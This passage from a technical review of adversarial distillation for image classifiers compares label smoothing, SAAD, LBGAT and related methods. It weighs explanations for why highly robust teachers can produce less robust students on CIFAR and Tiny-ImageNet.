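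The training schedule also matters. Al-Najjar and colleagues trained for 100 epochs with a learning rate that rises and then falls smoothly, and their PGD-AT baseline on CIFAR-10 lost only 0.9 points of robust accuracy between its best and last checkpoints (47.17% and 46.26%). Their own method uses no hard labels. It penalizes squared differences between the student's logits and those of an ordinary teacher, on both clean and attacked images, and between the student's logits on clean images and on attacked ones. Its robust accuracy was 50.56% at the early-stopped checkpoint and 50.63% at the last, so it showed no overfitting. TRADES was nearly as robust, at 50.26% and 49.97%. The two methods differed more in clean accuracy, with 86.33% for theirs and 84.09% for TRADES. These are averages over three runs.

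### Does plain label smoothing?

Label smoothing, which needs no teacher, moves a fixed share of the probability from the true class to all the classes equally. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) explains that this forces the network to learn small logit gaps. Adversarial training has a similar effect on the logits. In the earlier example with three classes, the smoothed label removed the push on the cat logit but still trained the student to give dog and truck equal probability. If the information about similar classes is what helps, a teacher's soft labels should work better than label smoothing.

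Wu (2023), in a master's thesis with the same title as the ADR paper, reports numbers for this comparison. As ADR's temperature goes to infinity, the teacher's prediction becomes uniform and ADR reduces to label smoothing, so one grid of settings covers both. Wu trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, selected them by early stopping, and tested them with AutoAttack.

| Labels | Best AutoAttack accuracy |
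|---|---|
| One-hot | 48.8% |
| Label smoothing | 49.8% |
| ADR, fixed temperature and mixing share | 49.9% |
| ADR, fixed temperature, annealed mixing share | 50.2% |
| ADR, both annealed | 50.4% |

Label smoothing provides about 1.0 points of the 1.6-point gain. With fixed settings, the teacher's labels are practically no better than uniform ones. They do better only when the share of the teacher's prediction grows during training, whereas label smoothing's best score was 49.8% with or without that schedule. So the information in the teacher's labels probably contributes something, but no more than about 0.6 points here. Even this may be an overestimate, because Wu tried many more settings for ADR than for label smoothing and reports the best of each.

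Label smoothing also worked best with less softening than ADR, at a fixed share of 0.3 compared with 0.7. A student can apparently use a much softer label if the softness reflects what the image looks like. ADR's advantage over label smoothing might be larger on CIFAR-100, where similar classes are more common, but the grid covers only CIFAR-10.

The grid also helps explain why LTD collapsed. At a share of 0.9, label smoothing gives 0.19 to the true class and 0.09 to each of the others, yet PGD-AT with these labels still scored 48.6%. Flat labels alone therefore don't destroy robustness. A likelier cause is LTD's second loss term, which compares the student's outputs on clean and attacked images. When the outputs are nearly uniform, they differ very little even if the attack changes the predicted class, so the term hardly penalizes the change.

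### What a larger robust teacher adds

Wu and colleagues also present ADR as better than distillation from a separate teacher, but their comparison uses ADR combined with weight averaging and AWP. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, that combination scored 28.50%, compared with 26.70% for RSLAD, 25.84% for IAD and 25.65% for ARD. ADR alone scored 26.87%, about the same as RSLAD, and RSLAD scored higher in Li and colleagues' reproduction.

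On CIFAR-10, a larger, robust teacher seems to help more than self-distillation. ADR, a self-distillation method, reached 50.38% alone and 51.18% with weight averaging and AWP. With a robust WideResNet-34-10 as teacher, AdaAD and CGARD bring a ResNet-18 to about 52% to 53%. The teacher's advantage is therefore roughly one to three points, but this is a rough estimate because the recipes differ. The teacher in Lee and Chung's AdaAD experiments has the same architecture and AutoAttack score as the LTD entry on RobustBench. If it is the same network, their students learned from a teacher that had itself learned from soft labels.

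## Why a more robust teacher can produce a less robust student

A ResNet-18 trained by RSLAD on CIFAR-10 reached 52.21% under AutoAttack when its teacher was the LTD network, which itself scores 56.94%. When Lee and Chung instead used the top network on RobustBench, which scores 73.71%, the student reached only 44.07%, less than the 46.46% that TRADES gave with no teacher. The most likely reason is that some very robust teachers are almost certain about images that a small student can't learn to classify robustly. Their soft labels for those images are practically hard labels, so robust overfitting returns. Much of the drop in robustness comes late in training, so early stopping would probably avoid a good part of it.

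### Robust saturation and the capacity gap

Zi and colleagues reported the problem in 2021, after distilling a ResNet-18 from six teachers with RSLAD. The student's AutoAttack accuracy rose with teacher size up to a WideResNet-34-10, which they put at about 4.5 times the student's size, then fell with a WideResNet-34-20 and a WideResNet-70-16. They called this robust saturation and attributed it to a capacity gap, meaning that the largest teachers were too complex for the student to copy. When the teacher was smaller than the WideResNet-34-10, the student could be more robust than its teacher.

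Zi and colleagues' experiment can't separate the effect of a teacher's size from the effect of its training. The four smaller teachers were trained with TRADES, but the two largest came from another research group, which used its own training method. The student's accuracy started to fall at the switch to those two teachers.

Lee and Chung tested the capacity explanation by distilling 15 teachers from RobustBench into ResNet-18 students with six methods. The table lists nine of the teachers. The student column shows AutoAttack accuracy averaged over the six methods, and the last column shows a measure explained below.

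| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher's robust accuracy | Students' robust accuracy | Transferable samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 73.71% | 43.17% | 19.9% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 67.73% | 48.10% | 54.0% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 64.20% | 50.20% | 67.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 63.38% | 42.05% | 14.9% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 61.55% | 41.81% | 21.8% |
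| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 59.53% | 48.50% | 64.5% |
| ResNet-18, slightly modified | 13 million | 58.50% | 46.72% | 42.1% |
| WideResNet-34-10 (LTD) | 46 million | 56.94% | 51.87% | 98.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 55.54% | 45.37% | 36.9% |

Teacher size explains little of this. The four WideResNet-28-10 teachers have the same number of parameters, yet their students' averages range from 41.81% to 48.50%. A WideResNet-70-16 teacher, with seven times as many parameters, did better than any of them. The last row is the strongest evidence against the capacity explanation, because the teacher has the same architecture as its students, yet they were less robust than models trained with TRADES.

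A teacher's own robustness predicts its students' robustness hardly any better. Across the 15 teachers, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.33 between a teacher's AutoAttack accuracy and its students' average. A more robust teacher is therefore not a safer choice, but it isn't reliably worse either.

### Transferable samples and adversarial variance

The teachers that failed had two things in common. They were very confident on images that an attack on the student had altered, and their students overfitted. Entropy measures the confidence:

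$$H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

The entropy of a prediction is 0 when the prediction is certain and about 2.30 when ten classes are equally likely. Two of the RSLAD students overfit. Between its best epoch and its last, the student of the 73.71% teacher lost 5.4 points of PGD-20 accuracy, and the student of the 63.38% teacher lost 7.0. The students of the 56.94% and 64.20% teachers lost 0.2 points or less.

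Lee and Chung traced the confidence to attacks that don't transfer from student to teacher. Let $\delta_s$ be a perturbation made to attack the student and $\delta_t$ one made to attack the teacher, and let $t$ be the teacher's output probabilities. An image is a transferable adversarial sample if

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(t(x+\delta_s)\,\|\,t(x)\big)\ \ge\ \mathrm{KL}\big(t(x+\delta_s)\,\|\,t(x+\delta_t)\big).$$

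A sample is transferable if the attack on the student moves the teacher's prediction closer to its prediction under a direct attack than to its clean prediction. Suppose the teacher gives 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for truck on a clean image, and 0.50, 0.42 and 0.08 under its own attack. If the student's attack moves the teacher's prediction to 0.65, 0.29 and 0.06, the divergence is 0.23 from the clean prediction and 0.05 from the attacked one, so the sample is transferable. If the prediction only moves to 0.88, 0.10 and 0.02, the divergences are 0.003 and 0.33, and the sample isn't transferable. The teacher's top class is cat in every case, so this criterion is weaker than ordinary attack transfer, which requires a wrong answer.

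The share of transferable samples follows the students' accuracy closely, with a correlation of about 0.94 over the 15 teachers. But it depends on the student as well as the teacher, and measuring it requires a trained student. An overfitted student may well have weaknesses that its teacher lacks, in which case the low share would be partly a result of the student's failure. The share also changes with training. For the 73.71% teacher, it was just under 10% when Lee and Chung split the training set at epoch 90, compared with 19.9% in their main comparison.

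That split was an attempt to test cause and effect. After 90 ordinary epochs, they continued training on only one group of images.

| Images used after epoch 90 | Number | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 44.42% |
| Only non-transferable | 45,161 | 43.05% |
| Only transferable | 4,839 | 44.00% |

The transferable tenth of the data did more for the student's robustness than the other nine tenths. Removing every non-transferable image still left the student less robust than TRADES, so those images can't be the whole problem, and having too few useful ones also hurts.

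Their second measure, adversarial variance, captures how much the student depends on the particular images it was trained on. Train several students on different datasets $D$, attack each one separately on the same test image, and call the resulting predictions $\hat y$. Let $\bar y$ be their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to 1. With $y$ the true label as a vector of probabilities, the expected cross-entropy under attack then splits into three parts:

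$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(y,\hat y)\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\Big[-\sum_i y_i\log y_i\Big]}_{\text{label noise}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(y\|\bar y)\big]}_{\text{adversarial bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x,D}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar y\|\hat y)\big]}_{\text{adversarial variance}}.$$

Bias is the error of the average student, and variance is the disagreement among students. With two classes, if two students give the correct class of an attacked image probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the variance is 0.22. If they give it 0.6 and 0.5, the variance is 0.005. Lee and Chung estimated variance by splitting CIFAR-10 into halves, training one student on each half, and repeating with a second split. The variance was 0.3058 with the 63.38% teacher and 0.0834 with the 73.71% teacher, but only 0.0059 with the LTD teacher.

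High variance is nearly the same thing as overfitting, so the correlation between them explains little. Better evidence comes from an experiment that mixed true labels into the soft labels of the 64.20% teacher, one of the effective ones. The student's variance rose with each increase in the share of true labels. The teacher and its robustness stayed the same throughout, so more confident labels alone can raise the variance.

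### SAAD: giving uncertain images more weight

Lee and Chung built a remedy on this called Sample-wise Adaptive Adversarial Distillation (SAAD). It multiplies each image's distillation loss by the teacher's entropy on the attacked image:

$$L_{\mathrm{SAAD}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N H\big(t(x_i+\delta_i)\big)\,L_{\mathrm{AD}}(x_i,\delta_i).$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{AD}}$ is the loss of AdaAD with IGDM. If the teacher gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for one image, that image's weight is 0.90. If it gives one class 0.99 for another image and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, the weight is 0.08, so the first image counts about eleven times as much.

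Entropy serves as a proxy for transferability here because checking the actual criterion would require attacking the teacher at every training step. Lee and Chung support the substitution with a lower bound. The difference between the two divergences in their criterion is at least $H(t(x+\delta_s))+\log m$, where $m$ is the smallest probability the teacher gives any class under its own attack. They concede that the bound is uninformative for overconfident teachers, whose $m$ is tiny. But the bound is never positive for any teacher, because with $C$ classes, entropy is at most $\log C$ and $\log m$ is at most $-\log C$. The support for the substitution is therefore empirical, and it is moderately good. In a random pair of one transferable and one non-transferable sample, the transferable one has the higher entropy about 77% of the time.

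SAAD's AutoAttack gains with teachers that had failed are large. These figures are averages over three runs.

| Dataset and student | Teacher | TRADES | Best earlier distillation method | SAAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 73.71% | 46.46% | 44.94% | 50.34% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 63.38% | 46.46% | 44.76% | 50.35% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 73.71% | 46.50% | 43.57% | 49.88% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 63.38% | 46.50% | 44.83% | 48.29% |
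| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 42.66% | 22.32% | 24.81% | 27.58% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, modified ResNet-18 | 31.30% | 13.33% | 22.52% | 23.42% |

SAAD also averages the student's weights from epoch 95 onwards, which the earlier methods in this table don't do. When Lee and Chung added weight averaging to all of them, with the 63.38% teacher and a ResNet-18, AdaAD with IGDM rose from 44.76% to 48.18% and SAAD's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 2.2. Weight averaging therefore accounts for more of the original lead than entropy weighting does. It also raised ARD from 40.79% to 46.12% and RSLAD from 40.57% to 46.60%, without changing the labels.

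The weighting seems to address the right problem. With the 73.71% teacher, SAAD cut the late drop in PGD-20 accuracy from 5.44 points under plain RSLAD to 0.93 and roughly halved adversarial variance. Weighting by the teacher's entropy on clean images worked less well, with 48.11% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 50.34% for SAAD, so the teacher's response to the attack matters. A variant, SAAD-C, adds distillation on clean images and gives most weight in that term to the images that SAAD down-weights. With the 63.38% teacher, it raised clean accuracy from 83.69% to 86.39%, while robust accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Increasing the amount of clean distillation removed most of the benefit, lowering robust accuracy to 40.78%.

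SAAD adds little when the teacher is good. With a larger LTD teacher that scores 57.71%, the student reached 52.69% using SAAD and 52.55% using AdaAD with IGDM. The smaller LTD teacher produced a better student, at 53.45% using AdaAD with IGDM. Someone who can choose the teacher would gain more by switching to LTD than by using SAAD with the most robust network on RobustBench.

### Images the student can't learn robustly

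Neither transferability nor variance explains why a confident label should hurt the student. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, look for an explanation in a fixed group of training images. They trained 60 networks of the same architecture: ten with PGD-AT, ten with TRADES, and ten with ARD from each of four teachers. They took each network from the epoch with its highest robust test accuracy and attacked it with ten-step PGD on the whole CIFAR-10 training set. The images that all 60 networks misclassified under attack form the robustly unlearnable set, and those that all 60 classified correctly form the learnable set.

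For ResNet-18, 5,217 of the 50,000 training images were unlearnable and 21,899 were learnable. The unlearnable set shrinks as networks grow, from 8,979 images for MobileNetV2 to 1,697 for WideResNet-28-10 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10, so it can't consist mainly of mislabelled or corrupted images. Both the unlearnable set and the harm from a confident teacher also depend on the attacker's budget. The last two columns of the table give the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 students at each budget.

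| Limit | Unlearnable images | LTD teacher, entropy 1.906 | 63.38% teacher, entropy 0.198 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 | 80.18% | 79.46% |
| 4/255 | 642 | 72.03% | 65.47% |
| 6/255 | 2,518 | 63.37% | 52.34% |
| 8/255 | 5,217 | 55.47% | 41.85% |
| 10/255 | 7,865 | 48.11% | 35.31% |

The choice between these teachers barely matters when hardly any images are unlearnable, but the gap grows to 13.6 points at the standard perturbation budget. This fits the explanation well, although smaller budgets also make the whole task easier and probably reduce overfitting for other reasons.

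Images are classed as "unlearnable" by the network's performance at the peak epoch. By the end of PGD-AT, a ResNet-18 classifies nearly all of them correctly under attack, and a random-label test suggests that it does so by memorizing them. Lee and Chung shuffled the labels within the unlearnable set and trained again. The network fitted the wrong labels almost perfectly, and its robust test accuracy followed the same curve as before, including the late decline. When they shuffled the labels of the same number of learnable images, test accuracy fell sharply. The correct labels of the unlearnable images therefore contributed practically nothing to robustness.

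They also varied the number of unlearnable images directly, replacing up to 20% of a learnable training set with them. As they added more, robust test accuracy fell further under both PGD-AT and distillation from the 63.38% teacher. It stayed stable with the LTD teacher, whose student never reached 100% on the training set because it left many of the unlearnable images unfitted.

Memorizing these images makes the network less robust on other images that it still recognizes. Between the best and last checkpoints of PGD-AT, 10.2% of test images went from robust to not robust, and only 3.3% went the other way. Without an attack, the final network still correctly classified more than 95% of the images that had lost robustness.

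### A model with two features

To show how confident labels could cause this, Lee and Chung analyse a simpler problem with two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each image consists of several patches with $d$ values each. One patch carries the signal, and the others contain random noise of scale $\nu$. The signal patch is $a\,y\,u$ in a learnable image and $a\,y\,v$ in an unlearnable one, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions and $a$ is the strength of the signal. Both directions are robust features, but the student's weights must stay perpendicular to $v$, so its output on an unlearnable image depends only on the noise.

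The two teachers are equally good on learnable images. They differ on the others.

- The "good" teacher can't see $v$ either and gives both classes a probability of one half.
- The "bad" teacher uses $v$ and is almost certain of the right class.

"Bad" describes only the match with this student. As a classifier, the bad teacher is the better of the two.

Let $m$ be the student's output multiplied by $y$, so that a positive $m$ means a correct answer, and let $p$ be the probability the teacher gives the true class. With $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$, the derivative of the distillation loss is

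$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m}=\sigma(m)-p,$$

which is again the student's probability minus the target. At the start $m$ is close to 0 and $\sigma(m)$ close to one half. For an unlearnable image the good teacher's target is also one half, so there is no push. The bad teacher's target is almost 1, so training pushes $m$ upwards with a force of about one half. The student can raise $m$ only by responding to the noise in that particular image.

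The proof compares how fast the student picks up signal and noise. Lee and Chung give it a cubic activation, which makes learning self-reinforcing. If $z$ is a unit's response to a patch $x$, each training step increases $z$ by an amount proportional to $\eta z^2\|x\|_2^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Growth is slow at first, then explosive, and $z$ becomes large after roughly $1/(\eta z_0\|x\|_2^2)$ steps from a starting value $z_0$. With initial weights of scale $\omega$, the times are about

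$$T_{\mathrm{signal}}\approx\frac{1}{\eta\,\omega\,a^3},\qquad T_{\mathrm{noise}}\approx\frac{N}{\eta\,\omega\,\nu^3 d^{3/2}}.$$

The factor $N$, the number of training images, appears because almost every image contains $u$, but only one contains any given noise patch. The analysis assumes the signal is strong enough for the student to learn it first. Once it has, its margins on the learnable images are large, so the gradients from those images are small. Any gradient from the unlearnable images then determines how the student changes for the rest of training.

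The first theorem covers adversarial training without a teacher. In both of its cases the student learns $u$.

1. If every training image is learnable, the student's responses to noise stay at their tiny initial size and its robust test error goes to zero.
2. If a few images are unlearnable, the student memorizes the noise in at least one of them, and its robust test error is at least about one half.

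The second theorem says the same about distillation, always with a few unlearnable images present. A good teacher leads to the first outcome and a bad teacher to the second. In formulas, where $w_r$ is the weight vector of unit $r$ and $x_{i,j}$ is noise patch $j$ of image $i$, and leaving out logarithmic factors,

$$\text{good: } \max_{i,j,r}|\langle w_r,x_{i,j}\rangle|\lesssim \omega\nu\sqrt d,\qquad \text{bad: } \max_{j,r}\,y_i\langle w_r,x_{i,j}\rangle\gtrsim 1\ \text{ for some unlearnable } i.$$

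The proof for the bad teacher is short because training with it produces gradients that differ from those of hard labels by an exponentially small amount. Memorized noise harms the student at test time, when the attacker adds a perturbation that imitates the memorized pattern and overpowers the signal. The guarantee for the good teacher holds only for a limited training time, but by the end of that time the bad teacher's student has already memorized noise.

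These theorems describe a stylized case and depend heavily on several assumptions. They assume the student cannot detect $v$, whereas some features are presumably just harder than others for a ResNet-18 to detect. They consider only two extreme teachers, one totally uncertain and the other nearly certain. The number of unlearnable images may grow only with the logarithm of $d$, while in the ResNet-18 experiments they make up a tenth of the data. The theory also requires $d$ to be at least about $N^2$, which for CIFAR-10 would be 2.5 billion values per patch.

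The most doubtful assumption seems to be that the attacker can change only the signal patch during training, though it can change everything at test time. Lee and Chung argue that if distillation fails even under such an idealized attack, the teacher's labels must be the cause. But the restriction could equally make failure easier to prove, since the student never trains against the perturbations that later fool it. Real adversarial training would penalize at least some of the memorized patterns.

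Simulations suggest that the result may hold even when the dimension doesn't meet the theorems' requirements. With 200 training images and 100 values per patch, far from what the theorems require, students of the bad teacher still reached 100% robust training accuracy while their robust test accuracy fell sharply, and students of the good teacher stayed robust.

### Five methods and two teachers

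Lee and Chung then compared two real teachers across five distillation methods, using ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10. The confident teacher is a WideResNet-70-16 that scores 66.10% under AutoAttack and has an average entropy of 0.059 on unlearnable images. The uncertain one is the larger LTD network, which scores 57.71% and has an entropy of 1.882.

The accuracies they report are from the final epoch, but they also give each student's drop from its peak, which makes it possible to estimate the comparison with early stopping. The last two columns of this table give the uncertain teacher's advantage in points of PGD-20 accuracy. The peak estimates hold only if the reported drops are also for PGD-20, as they are in the SAAD experiments.

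| Method | AutoAttack, confident teacher | AutoAttack, uncertain teacher | PGD-20 advantage, last epoch | PGD-20 advantage, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07% | 49.62% | 12.6 | 5.0 |
| IAD | 40.49% | 48.66% | 10.9 | 4.0 |
| RSLAD | 38.40% | 49.86% | 14.0 | 6.9 |
| AdaAD | 40.51% | 52.08% | 14.2 | 6.7 |
| AdaAD with IGDM | 43.91% | 52.73% | 10.8 | 6.4 |
| Average | 40.68% | 50.59% | 12.5 | 5.8 |

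The less robust teacher produced the more robust student with every method, by 8 to 12 points under AutoAttack. Its students lost an average of 0.5 points of PGD-20 accuracy after their peak, compared with 7.2 for students of the confident, more robust teacher. Adding those losses back cuts the average PGD-20 gap from 12.5 points to 5.8, so early stopping should remove a little over half of it.

The remaining 5.8 points are a real difference in how useful the teachers are. Late overfitting doesn't explain them, though the same process may begin before the peak. The LTD teacher's labels may help with learnable images too. We don't know how large the gap would be under AutoAttack, since the reported drops cover only one attack.

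### Choosing a teacher by its entropy

The explanation suggests a way to screen teachers before distilling from them. Lee and Chung propose choosing one with high average entropy on the unlearnable images. Training 60 networks to find those images would defeat the purpose, so they use a shortcut:

1. Train one network of the student's architecture with PGD-AT and take it at its peak.
2. Collect the training images that it misclassifies under attack.
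3. Give the attacked versions of those images to each candidate teacher and average the entropy of its outputs.

They tried this on 19 teachers from RobustBench. The correlation between the entropy and the student's final robust accuracy was above 0.9, whether they found the images with PGD-AT or TRADES. Clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy did not help choose a teacher. The procedure requires one adversarial training run. After that, screening another teacher takes minutes rather than a full distillation.

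High entropy alone can't make a good teacher, because a network that gave every class the same probability would get the highest possible score and teach the student nothing. The criterion makes sense only for teachers that already classify the learnable images well, as all the RobustBench candidates do. Because the student's accuracy is measured at the final epoch, the correlation partly reflects which teachers prevent late overfitting, and it might be weaker for students trained with early stopping.

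It is also unclear how much the choice of images matters. Lee and Chung compare their criterion with the teacher's clean and robust accuracy, but comparing it with the teacher's average entropy on the whole training set would be a stricter test. LTD softens its labels on every image, so the LTD teachers would probably score well on average entropy too.

### Weighing the three explanations

The capacity gap is the weakest of the three explanations, at least if capacity means the teacher's size. The ResNet-18 teacher that failed to help a ResNet-18 student is evidence against it, and so is a self-distillation experiment in Lee and Chung's later paper. That experiment used two teachers of identical capacity, taken from the best and last epochs of a single PGD-AT run of a ResNet-18. Distilling from the best-epoch teacher reduced the student's overfitting, while distilling from the last-epoch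 teacher made it worse.

This experiment also doesn't fully fit the two-feature model, in which the bad teacher is confident because it can use a robust feature that the student can't. A last-epoch ResNet-18 has no such advantage and is presumably confident because it memorized its training images. The harm seems to come from confident labels on images that the student can't yet classify robustly, whatever the source of the confidence. The slightly modified ResNet-18 that scores 58.50% may differ from both. Its synthetic training images could have taught it features that a network of its size can represent but can't learn from CIFAR-10's 50,000 images.

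Poor transfer of attacks from student to teacher predicts failure well, but it is better understood as a symptom than as a cause. If a teacher has a robust feature that the student lacks, an attack on the student will rarely disturb that feature, and the teacher will stay confident. The unlearnable-set account can therefore explain why attacks don't transfer, but poor transfer doesn't explain why the student memorizes. The unlearnable-set account also has stronger experimental support, because shuffling labels and changing the share of unlearnable images are direct interventions.

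An older result supports the idea that the labels have to be uncertain on the right images. Zi and colleagues ran RSLAD with uniformly smoothed labels in place of a robust teacher's soft labels. AutoAttack accuracy was 47.88% at the best checkpoint and 43.92% at the last, compared with 51.49% and 51.32% with the teacher's labels. Smoothing gives every image the same confidence, so the student is still trained toward that confidence on images it can't learn. The result isn't decisive, because a different amount of smoothing might have worked better.

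The student's capacity still matters under the third explanation, because fewer images are unlearnable for a larger student. Zi and colleagues were probably right that a small student can't copy everything some teachers have learned, but a teacher's parameter count doesn't reliably predict which teachers those are. The main reason for caution about the two newer explanations is that nearly all the evidence for them comes from the same two researchers, mostly with ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10.

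### PGD-AT or TRADES as the baseline

Whether this counts as interference depends on the baseline. In Lee and Chung's SAAD experiments, PGD-AT scored 40.85% with a ResNet-18, 5.6 points below TRADES. For all 15 teachers, the average student beat PGD-AT. Five of the 15 averages fell below TRADES, one by only 0.06 points. So distillation from a confident teacher can do worse than TRADES, but it hardly ever does worse than PGD-AT, the baseline most similar to ARD.

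The two-feature model predicts that a bad teacher's labels will give the same result as hard labels. With the 63.38% teacher, ARD scored 40.79%, IAD 40.70% and RSLAD 40.57%, all within 0.3 points of PGD-AT, which uses hard labels. The students gained little or nothing from this teacher, and they also lacked the soft targets that TRADES would have given them.

Early stopping could also change the comparison with TRADES. The PGD-AT score looks like a last-epoch result, since it is far below what Wu and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached with early stopping. If the distilled students' scores are also from the last epoch, adding back the late drop puts the RSLAD student of the 73.71% teacher at about 52.6% under PGD-20 and that of the 63.38% teacher at about 49.0%. TRADES scored 48.8%, and it usually loses little late in training: in Zi and colleagues' experiments, its AutoAttack accuracy was 49.23%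 at the best checkpoint and 49.27% at the last. By this rough estimate, early stopping would turn the first student's clear interference into a gain of a few points over TRADES and the second's into a tie.

The effect also varies by dataset. On CIFAR-100, with a 42.66% teacher, three of the six earlier distillation methods fell below TRADES and three beat it. On Tiny-ImageNet, all six beat TRADES by 4 to 9 points, even though Lee and Chung class their 31.30% teacher as ineffective.

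## Teachers trained on clean or weakly attacked images

A teacher trained only on clean images usually classifies them better than a robust network does, but attacks break it completely, so it has no robustness to pass on. Researchers use such teachers to recover the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training, and this mostly works. Robustness held steady when the clean network trained alongside the student, but usually fell by one to six points when a clean teacher took over part of a robust teacher's role.

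### Which image the clean teacher labels

A teacher trained on clean images can label either the original image or the perturbed one. Suppose it gives a clean image of a cat probabilities of 0.97 for cat, 0.02 for dog and 0.01 for truck. This target is safe for the student but barely differs from the true label. Because attacks often transfer between networks, the same teacher might give the perturbed image probabilities of 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05, and a student trained to match them would learn to classify the cat as a dog.

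Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022), in *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*, use the teacher's output on the perturbed image but mix in the true label $y$. Their method, AKD, minimizes

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(\alpha\,t(x+\delta)+(1-\alpha)\,y,\ s(x+\delta)\big).$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the target in the example becomes 0.60, 0.375 and 0.025, so cat again has the highest probability. As one would expect, they found that the mixing helped especially with ordinary teachers.

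Showing an ordinary teacher only clean images does not remove the conflict between clean accuracy and robustness. With a ResNet-18 as both teacher and student on CIFAR-10, AKD with an ordinary teacher raised clean accuracy from 84.22% to 86.28% but lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 46.99% to 44.63%. RSLAD, which shows the teacher only clean images, reached 85.47% and 46.11% with an ordinary teacher, so both the gain and the loss were smaller. Part of this difference may come from tuning, since Maroto and colleagues chose AKD's settings for clean accuracy in that experiment.

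### A clean network that trains alongside the student

*Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (Cui, Liu and colleagues) also gives the clean network only the original image. In BGAT, the simpler version of the method, the clean network is trained first and kept fixed. The student then minimizes the mean squared difference between its logits on the perturbed image, $z_s(x+\delta)$, and the clean network's logits on the original, $z_c(x)$. The true label is used only to generate the attack.

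They expect the clean network's logits to teach the student which classes are alike, because its mistakes are more sensible than those of an adversarially trained network, which can mistake a dog for a truck. They also argue that clean accuracy follows almost automatically. PGD looks for the perturbation with the highest loss, so a student that matches the clean network there should match it at least as well on the original image. This argument is only approximately right, because PGD raises the cross-entropy while training lowers the squared logit difference, and these two losses need not peak at the same point.

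The full method, LBGAT, trains both networks from scratch together:

$$\min_{\theta_s,\theta_c}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{MSE}\big(z_s(x+\delta),z_c(x)\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,c(x)\big)\Big],\qquad \beta=1,$$

where $c(x)$ is the clean network's vector of output probabilities. The squared difference now affects both networks, so it also pulls the clean network's logits towards what the student can manage under attack. Take a simplified case with two classes, in which the student can reach a logit gap of only 1 on a perturbed image. A fixed teacher might demand a gap of 10. A learnable teacher with gap $m$ minimizes $(m-1)^2+\log(1+e^{-m})$, which is smallest at about $m=1.12$. Its target therefore stays within the student's reach, unlike the confident labels that cause overfitting with some robust teachers.

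Cui and colleagues used a WideResNet-34-10 as the student and a much smaller ResNet-18 as the clean network, so LBGAT isn't a compression method. The table compares it with TRADES at two values of the weight $\lambda$.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, $\lambda=1$ | 88.64% | 48.11% | 62.37% | 22.24% |
| TRADES, $\lambda=6$ | 84.92% | 52.64% | 56.50% | 26.87% |
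| LBGAT | 88.22% | 52.86% | 70.03% | 27.05% |
| LBGAT plus TRADES term, $\lambda=6$ | 81.98% | 53.14% | 60.43% | 29.34% |

Compared with the more robust TRADES network, LBGAT raises clean accuracy by 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.5 on CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy rises by only 0.2 points on each, too little to count as a gain, but it would normally fall as clean accuracy rises. On CIFAR-10, lowering $\lambda$ to 1 gives TRADES about the same clean accuracy as LBGAT but lowers its robust accuracy by 4.5 points. LBGAT therefore improves the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy instead of just moving to a different point on it.

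With the TRADES robustness term added, the student beats TRADES on both clean accuracy and robustness on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it gains half a point of robustness over TRADES but loses 2.9 points of clean accuracy.

A fixed clean teacher gives slightly higher clean accuracy but less robustness than a learnable one. On CIFAR-100, BGAT, which uses a fixed teacher, reached 71.27% clean accuracy and 28.70% under PGD-20, compared with 70.03% and 33.01% for LBGAT. This fits the idea that the learnable teacher sets more attainable targets, but the fixed teacher was an ensemble of two larger networks, which could also explain the difference. Adding a cross-entropy term with hard labels to the student's loss on CIFAR-10 lowered PGD-20 accuracy from 57.55% to 55.50% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

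However, the two networks need separate weights. When Cui and colleagues made them share convolutional layers, clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 64.89% and AutoAttack accuracy fell to 24.02%.

### One clean teacher and one robust teacher

Another way to handle the conflict is to divide the work. Zhao, Yu and colleagues, in *Enhanced Accuracy and Robustness via Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation*, train a small student with a clean teacher $t_c$ for original images and a robust teacher $t_r$ for perturbed ones. Their method, MTARD, minimizes

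$$w_c\,\mathrm{KL}\big(t_c(x)\,\|\,s(x)\big)+w_r\,\mathrm{KL}\big(t_r(x+\delta)\,\|\,s(x+\delta)\big).$$

The clean teacher never sees an attacked image, so it can't pass on its mistakes there. But the two terms pull the same weights in different directions, and the student may learn the easier task at the expense of the other. MTARD therefore adjusts $w_c$ and $w_r$ during training. It divides each loss by its value at the start to get the relative losses $\tilde L_c$ and $\tilde L_r$, then moves the weights towards the loss that has fallen less:

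$$w_r \leftarrow 0.025\,\frac{\tilde L_r}{\tilde L_c+\tilde L_r}+0.975\,w_r,\qquad w_c=1-w_r.$$

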